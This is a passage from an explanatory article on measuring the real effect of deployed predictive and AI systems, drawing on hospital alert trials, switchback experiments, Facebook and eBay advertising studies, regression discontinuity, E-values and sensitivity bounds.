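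Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group had died, a hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.99). The benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, whose hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). We would expect this pattern if the warnings caused the benefit, and the researchers had planned that analysis in advance. Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* reports that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had mortality as its main outcome.

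The interval only just excludes no effect, and the size of the benefit is uncertain. The model flagged roughly one patient in ten, so an overall fall of 0.7 percentage points implies about 7 fewer deaths per 100 flagged patients. That is a large effect for a warning message, although flagged patients received more intensive care. Another trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested an alert for weak pumping of the heart and found no difference in mortality (4.3% with the alert, 4.5% without, hazard ratio 1.00). That alert had a different purpose, so the trial doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues' result, but it shows that the benefit may not extend to other alerts of this type.

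### Randomising each message

An app that sends many messages can randomise whether it sends each one, a design called a microrandomised trial. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, which randomised its suggestions up to five times a day for 37 adults over 42 days. This design allows up to 7,770 randomisations, and each person serves as their own comparison.

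The method works best for outcomes that follow quickly. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* calls these proximal outcomes, meaning short-term results that researchers expect to lead to the long-term outcome. Because they are proxies, they can improve when the long-term outcome doesn't. If a prompt makes somebody walk 100 extra steps in the next half hour and 100 fewer that evening, the trial can show a gain although the daily total hasn't changed.

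Randomising messages also measures the effect of one more message rather than the effect of having the system. If a hospital hides a random half of its alerts, nurses see half as many as they would after a full launch, so the trial may miss the fatigue that the full number would cause. The hospital would have to randomise nurses or wards to measure that fatigue.

### Alternating periods when cases affect one another

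All the comparisons so far assume that one case's intervention doesn't change another case's outcome. Suppose a hospital has one emergency team, and alerts only change whom it visits first. Without alerts, 10% of patients deteriorate. In a trial where half of the patients have alerts, 8% of them deteriorate, but so do 12% of the others, who wait longer. The trial shows a benefit of 4 percentage points, although the overall rate is still 10%. The bias can also go the other way. If an AI agent takes half of a support team's customers, the rest get faster human help, which makes the agent look less useful than it is.

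A switchback experiment deals with this by giving everybody the same treatment at once and randomly deciding when to switch. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new pricing algorithm. Drivers in one city compete for the same passengers, so the company treats the whole city as one unit, flips a coin at set times to choose the algorithm, and compares periods with the new algorithm to periods with the old one. The sepsis paging trial that switched every seven days had a similar structure.

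The main difficulty is carryover, when one period's treatment affects the next. If the effect lasts two hours, an hour's results reflect a single algorithm only if that algorithm also ran for the previous two hours. With a coin flip every hour, a quarter of the hours meet this condition on average. With a flip every four hours, three-quarters do, but two weeks then contain 84 flips instead of 336. Bojinov and colleagues derive the best compromise for a given length of carryover.

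Precision depends on the number of flips rather than the number of customers, so the estimate can be noisy even in a huge city. A company that operates in several cities can flip a separate coin for each one, an approach that *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops. Alternating periods is also unsuitable for anything people can't unlearn, such as training.

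### A small logged share of random choices

An operator can also randomise a small share of the system's choices and log their probabilities, to preserve the overlap that off-policy evaluation needs. This doesn't measure the effect of having the system unless "do nothing" is one of the choices.

The more options share the random cases, the less precise each estimate is. If a support system picks at random among four replies in 2% of 100,000 conversations, each reply gets about 500 random cases, and a 60% success rate has a margin of error of about 4.3 points. Limiting the choice to the two most promising replies gives each 1,000 cases and a margin of error of 3 points, but leaves no evidence about the other two.

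Other researchers later reused the random choices in HeartSteps to study policies for new users. They included only the 27 people who had interacted with the app, so their results may not apply to people who ignore it.

The log can't be used for this purpose if the saved probabilities are wrong, for example because a later filter blocked some replies. The system should also choose randomly only among options that a competent person would consider acceptable. A hospital, for example, can randomise between two reasonable doses but should not include a dangerous one.

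### Objections to randomising

Many people object to withholding a helpful system, which is reasonable only if they know that it helps. Li and colleagues report that alerts for acute kidney injury looked helpful in seven of ten non-randomised studies, but not in three randomised trials. In their own trial, the alert led to many more treatments and tests, including new intravenous fluids for 82.6% of patients with the alert, compared with 61.8% of the control group. Kidney function was no better, and 19.9% of patients with the alert died in hospital, compared with 17.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

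An American trial with 6,030 patients also found no benefit. According to the NHS's *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, 21.3% of patients with the alert got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those without it. Physician's Weekly reported that in the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with the alert died, compared with 8.6% without it. Nobody knows why, and results from two hospitals may mislead, but they show that patients in the control group don't always do worse. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies and found no association between alerts and lower mortality, but did find less worsening of the injury.

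The objection is stronger when there is good evidence of a large benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that a holdout can't be used where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable, and find it easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay. People may also refuse the control condition, as developers in METR's study did.

Randomised trials of deployed systems are easier to run than they used to be. In the Nanjing trial, the alert software did the randomising, and the outcomes came from hospital records. The ethics board waived individual consent because the risk was minimal and asking patients might have affected the results. Most of the remaining difficulty is the time it takes to accumulate enough cases.

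Contamination occurs when the control group gets some of the intervention. In the electrocardiogram trial, as Taj and colleagues note, the researchers randomised patients rather than physicians, so a physician could learn from one patient's warning and apply the lesson to a control patient. If control patients get a quarter of the benefit, a true effect of 2 points will look like 1.5. This error usually makes the system look worse, so it can't easily explain a positive result.

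Randomising whole wards reduces contamination but needs more patients, because patients on the same ward have similar outcomes. For a trial that compares wards over the same period,

increase in sample size = 1 + (patients per ward − 1) × correlation within wards

A trial that randomises wards of 200 patients needs three times as many patients as one that randomises individuals, even if the correlation between outcomes within a ward is only 0.01. SCREEN's planners wanted to detect a fall in mortality from 3.13% to 2.46%. Randomising individuals would have taken about 19,000 patients, but they calculated that their stepped design needed 65,250.

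A trial can randomise access to the service, including its updates, rather than to one frozen version. This answers developers' objection that they will have replaced the system before the trial ends. Each version has a control group running at the same time, so each comparison remains fair. If the first version prevents 1 death per 100 patients and its replacement prevents 3, a trial split equally between them will show an average of 2. The operator should log which version was running, though there may be too few cases to judge each one separately. A frequently updated product may need a permanent holdout instead of a trial with an end date.

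### Fixing the analysis in advance

Even a perfectly randomised trial gives an analyst many ways to find a success. SCREEN had 11 secondary outcomes. If an alert had no effect and 11 outcomes were independent, at least one would still look statistically significant 43% of the time. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good causes the same problem. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of a false positive on a single outcome rises from 5% to about 14%.

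The remedy is to register the main outcome, sample size and analysis method before anyone sees the results. SCREEN's researchers registered the trial in September 2019, a month before it began, and planned no early checks of the results. They also specified which adjustments they would make, which was especially important because the benefit appeared only after adjustment, and readers would otherwise wonder how many models they had tried. During the pandemic they had to extend two periods and add an adjustment for COVID wards, but they explained these changes and published the plan before the results.

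People who will profit from a good result should not control the randomisation or the analysis. In SCREEN, a coordinator with no other role in the trial kept the list that determined when each ward would get the alert. In the electrocardiogram trial, two researchers designed the study and analysed the data, and Lin and colleagues disclose that both may benefit financially if other hospitals use the software. Their financial interest is a reason for an independent team to repeat the trial, but not to dismiss the result, because deaths are hard to miscount and the trial was registered.

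A company that can't afford an outside trial can still give the data to a statistician who has no stake in the product, with the groups labelled only A and B. The statistician decides on any exclusions and finishes the analysis before learning which group had the system.

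## What can be learned without randomisation

Some operators can't withhold a system from anyone, and others ask about its effect only after everyone has it. Both have to construct a comparison from their records. Advertising provides an unusually direct test of how well this works, because large platforms use machine learning to decide who sees an ad and also run randomised trials of the same ads. Researchers can measure a campaign's effect from the trial, then discard the control group and check whether adjusting the remaining records gives the same answer.

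### Facebook and eBay

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, did this for 15 American campaigns on Facebook. For each campaign, Facebook randomly chose a control group who never saw the ads. The other users saw an ad only if they visited Facebook during the campaign and the ad won an auction that favoured likely buyers. The people who saw the ads were therefore more active online and more likely to buy even without them.

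One retailer's campaign involved 25.5 million users. 0.045% of the eligible group bought something, compared with 0.033% of the control group, a difference of 0.012 percentage points. 37% of eligible users saw an ad, so the effect on those who did was 0.012 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.03 percentage points. That was a 73% increase on what they would otherwise have bought (95% interval 49% to 103%).

An advertiser without a control group would have compared eligible users who saw the ad (0.079% bought something) with those who didn't (0.025%), and reported an increase of 216%. (The paper gives 316%, which seems to be the ratio of the two rates rather than the increase.) The researchers then adjusted for age, location, online activity and many other characteristics, using five methods. The table shows the range of results for this campaign (number 4) and two others.

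| Campaign | Increase in purchases, by experiment | Increase after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 37% to 100% |
| 9 | 2.4% | 1,306% to 1,724% |
| 15 | 2.4% | −14% to −12% |

One of the five estimates for campaign 4 was 74%, almost exactly right, but an advertiser without the experiment couldn't have known which one to believe. In campaign 15, adjustment made an ad that slightly raised sales look harmful, but most errors were overestimates. In seven of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three.

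Better data and newer methods helped less than one might hope. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the test on 663 Facebook experiments with 1,673 measured outcomes, using more than 5,000 characteristics of each user. They tried two methods. One sorted users into 100 groups by their estimated probability of seeing the ad and, within each group, compared those who saw it with those who didn't. The other, double machine learning, is a doubly robust method that also predicts who will buy.

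| Outcome | Median increase, by experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The estimates from double machine learning differed significantly from the experimental results for 75% of outcomes, and those from the propensity groups did for 89%. Both methods usually improved on the unadjusted comparison, but double machine learning removed at least four-fifths of that comparison's error for only 20% to 42% of outcomes, depending on the type of outcome.

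*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) describes an experiment at eBay that showed what such errors can cost. For 60 days, eBay stopped bidding for most of its ads beside search results in areas that made up a random 30% of its American traffic.

| Method | Return on ad spending | Received for each $1 spent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | over 4,100% | over $42 |
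| Regression adjusted for time and place | over 1,400% | over $15 |
| Experiment | −63% (interval −124% to −3%) | $0.37 |

The ads brought in new customers and led occasional customers to buy more. But most of the money went towards reaching frequent shoppers, who would have found eBay anyway. In a separate test, eBay stopped paying for ads on searches that included its own name, and 99.5% of the lost clicks came through the free links instead.

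Adjustment has had successes elsewhere. In 1986 Robert LaLonde tested it against an experiment on a job-training programme, and many of the methods of the time failed to reproduce the experimental result. Guido Imbens later reproduced it from the same data with improved methods, as noted in the study of 15 campaigns. However, the experimental result was already well known by then, which makes it easier to find a method that works. It is also easier to reconstruct how trainees were chosen than how millions of automated auctions were decided.

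### Matching and weighting need every reason

Matching and weighting both use the propensity to make the treated and untreated cases comparable. The propensity is a case's probability of getting the intervention, given its recorded characteristics. Both methods assume that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, whatever decided who got the intervention had nothing to do with the outcome. They also need overlap, meaning that cases with any given set of characteristics could have been either treated or untreated.

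Analysts often support the assumption with a balance table, which shows that the two groups look alike after matching. In the 15 Facebook campaigns, matching made the groups very similar on nearly everything recorded, but many of the estimates were still badly wrong. A balance table can reveal a failed match, but it can't show whether the groups differ in something nobody recorded.

A more accurate propensity model wouldn't necessarily reduce the errors, because a model that predicted perfectly who would see an ad would leave nobody to compare them with. Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to missing data. Facebook's system updated its predictions throughout a campaign, but the researchers had most user characteristics only as they stood on the Sunday before it began. To reconstruct how users were selected to see an ad, they would have needed to know for every auction whether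 the ad took part, won, and reached the user's screen.

Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, so storing all that data would be very expensive. But a hospital that scores a few thousand patients an hour could cheaply store everything its software used.

Adjustment did comparatively better when few people would have bought without the ad. If nobody would have bought without it, there is no selection to correct. Adjustment also did better when many eligible users hadn't seen the ad, because there were more people to compare with those who had.

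### Writing down the trial first

Adjustment also can't fix a comparison in which follow-up starts at different times for the two groups. Epidemiologists avoid this problem with target trial emulation. They describe the randomised trial they would have liked to run, specifying who could enter, what the options were, when assignment and follow-up would start, and which outcome would count. They then reproduce each part of that trial from the records. The central rule is that a case becomes eligible, joins a group and starts follow-up at the same moment.

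Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025) discuss mobile stroke units in *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*. These are ambulances whose staff can diagnose and treat a stroke before the patient reaches hospital. An analyst who wants to know whether the units save lives can imagine a trial in which a dispatcher chooses at random between a unit and an ordinary ambulance when somebody calls for help. Follow-up should therefore start with the call.

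If the analyst instead followed the units' patients from the start of treatment, patients who died while waiting would be left out of the units' results but still counted in those of ordinary ambulances. The imagined trial also shows that the analyst should exclude patients outside the radius the units serve, because they had no chance of getting one.

The same exercise would have prevented the error with the useless coaching programme, where patients who finished seemed to die less often. A trial would have assigned patients on the day they could enrol, before anyone could know who would finish.

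Correct timing doesn't remove confounding, so emulation still needs the same assumption as matching. Churilov and colleagues suggest that callers who describe their symptoms well may be more likely to get a stroke unit. If those callers also tend to have milder strokes, the units will look better than they are.

### Just above and just below a threshold

A fixed score threshold leaves no untreated cases above it, but it creates a natural comparison at the threshold itself. If an alert fires at 0.60, patients who score 0.599 and 0.601 are almost identical, yet only the second gets an alert. A regression discontinuity design uses this:

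effect at the threshold = average outcome just above it − average outcome just below it

Few cases fall that close to the threshold, so the analyst usually fits a line to the outcomes on each side and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold. Suppose the share of patients who deteriorate rises with the score and reaches 20% just below 0.60, but is only 16% just above it. For every 100 patients at that score, the alert prevents 4 deteriorations.

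The key assumption is that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the threshold. It would fail if nurses repeated a measurement to get worrying patients over the threshold, or if the hospital also used it to allocate beds.

Researchers have used this design to evaluate Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. From 2012 to 2023, the system gave schools a risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9, based on more than 40 characteristics. The state's education department said the system's predictions "can lead to critical interventions that prevent students from actually dropping out".

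*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used nearly a decade of data to compare pupils on either side of the cut-offs for the risk labels. Wisconsin's system ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers couldn't reliably rule out that it had no benefit.

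Even a statewide system may have too few pupils near a cut-off for a precise estimate. Suppose 2,000 pupils are close to the cut-off on each side and about 80% graduate. The margin of error for a simple comparison is about 2.5 percentage points, and fitting a line on each side roughly doubles it to 5. A worthwhile improvement of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from zero.

Liu and colleagues report that the department gave schools no instructions for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did with the labels. A weak effect could therefore mean that schools ignored the labels or that the help they gave didn't work.

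With better records, an analyst could separate these explanations, as the Facebook researchers did when they allowed for users who never saw an ad. If a high-risk label raised the share of pupils who got tutoring by 10 percentage points and the graduation rate by 0.5 points, tutoring would have raised graduation by 0.5 ÷ 0.10, or 5 points, among the pupils who got it because of the label. This assumes that the label affected graduation only through tutoring.

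The Wisconsin estimate applies only to pupils near a cut-off. A label might change little for a pupil with a very high score, because teachers may already know about them, or that pupil might have the most to gain from extra help. The comparison also can't measure the effect of having the system at all, because schools received scores for pupils on both sides of the cut-off.

In the version of the study published in 2025, Perdomo and colleagues question whether individual predictions add much when inequality largely determines who drops out. They argue that choosing pupils by their school and district could direct help just as efficiently, even if individual scores are accurate and the help works. If so, the warning system should be compared with this cheaper method rather than with no targeting.

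### Checking for hidden causes

No test can prove that an analyst has recorded every relevant reason for treatment, but some checks can expose a problem. One is to repeat the analysis on a negative control, an outcome that the system couldn't have affected. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues found that older Americans vaccinated against flu were much less likely to die than the unvaccinated, even before the flu season began. The vaccine could have prevented almost no deaths at that point, so the vaccinated must have been healthier to start with.

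An operator can often use earlier data to check whether the groups already differed. Suppose customers who used an AI assistant spent 20% more than matched customers in the month after they first used it, but had also spent 15% more in the month before. Most of the difference was probably there already.

A negative control is informative only if the suspected hidden cause would affect it. Health affects deaths in every season, so deaths before the flu season were a good negative control. The odd- and even-numbered time blocks in the vasopressin study did not meet this condition.

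Another approach is to calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the whole result. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed the E-value for this in 2017. If RR is the ratio of the two groups' risks, inverted if it is below 1, then

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The Advance Alert Monitor programme, for example, was associated with 16% lower mortality. The ratio is 0.84, or 1.19 when inverted, which gives an E-value of 1.19 + √(1.19 × 0.19), or about 1.67. The E-value is about 1.46 for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, a 10% reduction.

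To explain away the 16%, a hidden cause would need to be linked to both the programme and mortality by a factor of at least 1.67, beyond anything the researchers adjusted for. Poor night staffing, for example, would be enough if it raised mortality by two-thirds and affected all the comparison patients but only 60% of the programme's patients. If it affected 60% of the comparison patients and 36% of the programme's, the same ratio, it would have to more than double mortality. The E-value is therefore a minimum, and a real hidden cause may need to be considerably stronger.

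An estimate with a high E-value can still be almost entirely bias. The lowest adjusted estimate for Facebook campaign 9 was an increase of 1,306%, but the increase measured in the experiment was 2.4%. The estimate is a ratio of about 14, which has an E-value of about 28. Few hidden causes in medicine are that strong, but somebody who has just put a product in an online basket could easily be 28 times as likely to buy it as other users, and such people may be 28 times as common among the people the system shows the ad to.

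An analyst can compare the hidden cause's possible strength with that of the recorded variables. Gordon and colleagues simulated a missing variable just strong enough to correct each estimate. For some campaigns, it had to have more explanatory power than all the recorded variables combined. A simpler check, which needs no experiment, is to remove the most important recorded variable and see how far the estimate moves. If the conclusion reverses, a hidden variable of similar strength could also reverse it.

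### Bounds instead of a single number

Analysts can also assume a limit on the strength of hidden causes and report the best and worst results consistent with it. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) presents such a method for estimating a policy's value from logged decisions. The analyst chooses a number Λ (lambda) and assumes that the true probability of each result is at most Λ times the probability estimated from the records, and at least that probability divided by Λ. Setting Λ to 1 assumes no hidden confounding.

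For a single decision that either succeeds or fails, with an estimated success rate of p, this gives

lowest success rate = the larger of p ÷ Λ and 1 − Λ(1 − p)

highest success rate = the smaller of Λp and 1 − (1 − p) ÷ Λ

Suppose the records suggest that a new policy would solve 70% of problems, and the current policy solves 60%.

| Λ | Possible success rate of the new policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
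| 1.2 | 64% to 75% |
| 1.5 | 55% to 80% |
| 2 | 40% to 85% |

The new policy is better as long as Λ is below about 1.33. The analyst can't learn the true Λ from the records and so has to argue for a plausible limit. These ranges leave out sampling error, which Bennett and colleagues' method can include.

The method also covers long sequences of decisions, but it assumes that hidden causes arise afresh at each step, whereas a patient's frailty or a family's decision to stop treatment lasts from one step to the next. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a lasting hidden cause can change a policy's value by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Bounds for the sepsis policies could therefore be far too narrow if they ignored lasting causes.

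### What an operator should report

An operator who can't randomise should describe the baseline as prominently as the result. In *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for researchers studying medicines in routine use, Ajabnoor (2026) recommends fixing the exact effect of interest and the statistical methods in a written plan, as for a trial. Without such a plan, an operator with five estimates between 37% and 100% can choose the most flattering one.

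For a support assistant, the report might state that an outside audit found 70% of its cases solved, and that an estimated 62% of all its cases would have been solved without it. It should explain that the 62% is based on customers with similar problems who wrote in during the same month but didn't get the assistant. It should also state the main assumption, that the records include every important reason why only some customers got the assistant.

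Reports should give the range next to the headline figure. If hidden causes could change the probability of the untreated outcomes by a factor of 1.2, the baseline could be anywhere from 54% to 68%, and the assistant's effect could be from about 2 to 16 percentage points, before sampling error. If the factor reached 1.27, the effect could be zero. Readers who suspect that the assistant got easier customers can then judge whether the difference could be large enough to overturn the result.

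An operator that has run a randomised trial of a similar system can repeat the Facebook test by discarding the control group and checking how close its adjusted estimate comes to the trial's result. It shouldn't use the error it finds as a standard correction, because dividing every adjusted estimate by three would have corrected far too much for campaign 4 and far too little for campaign 9.
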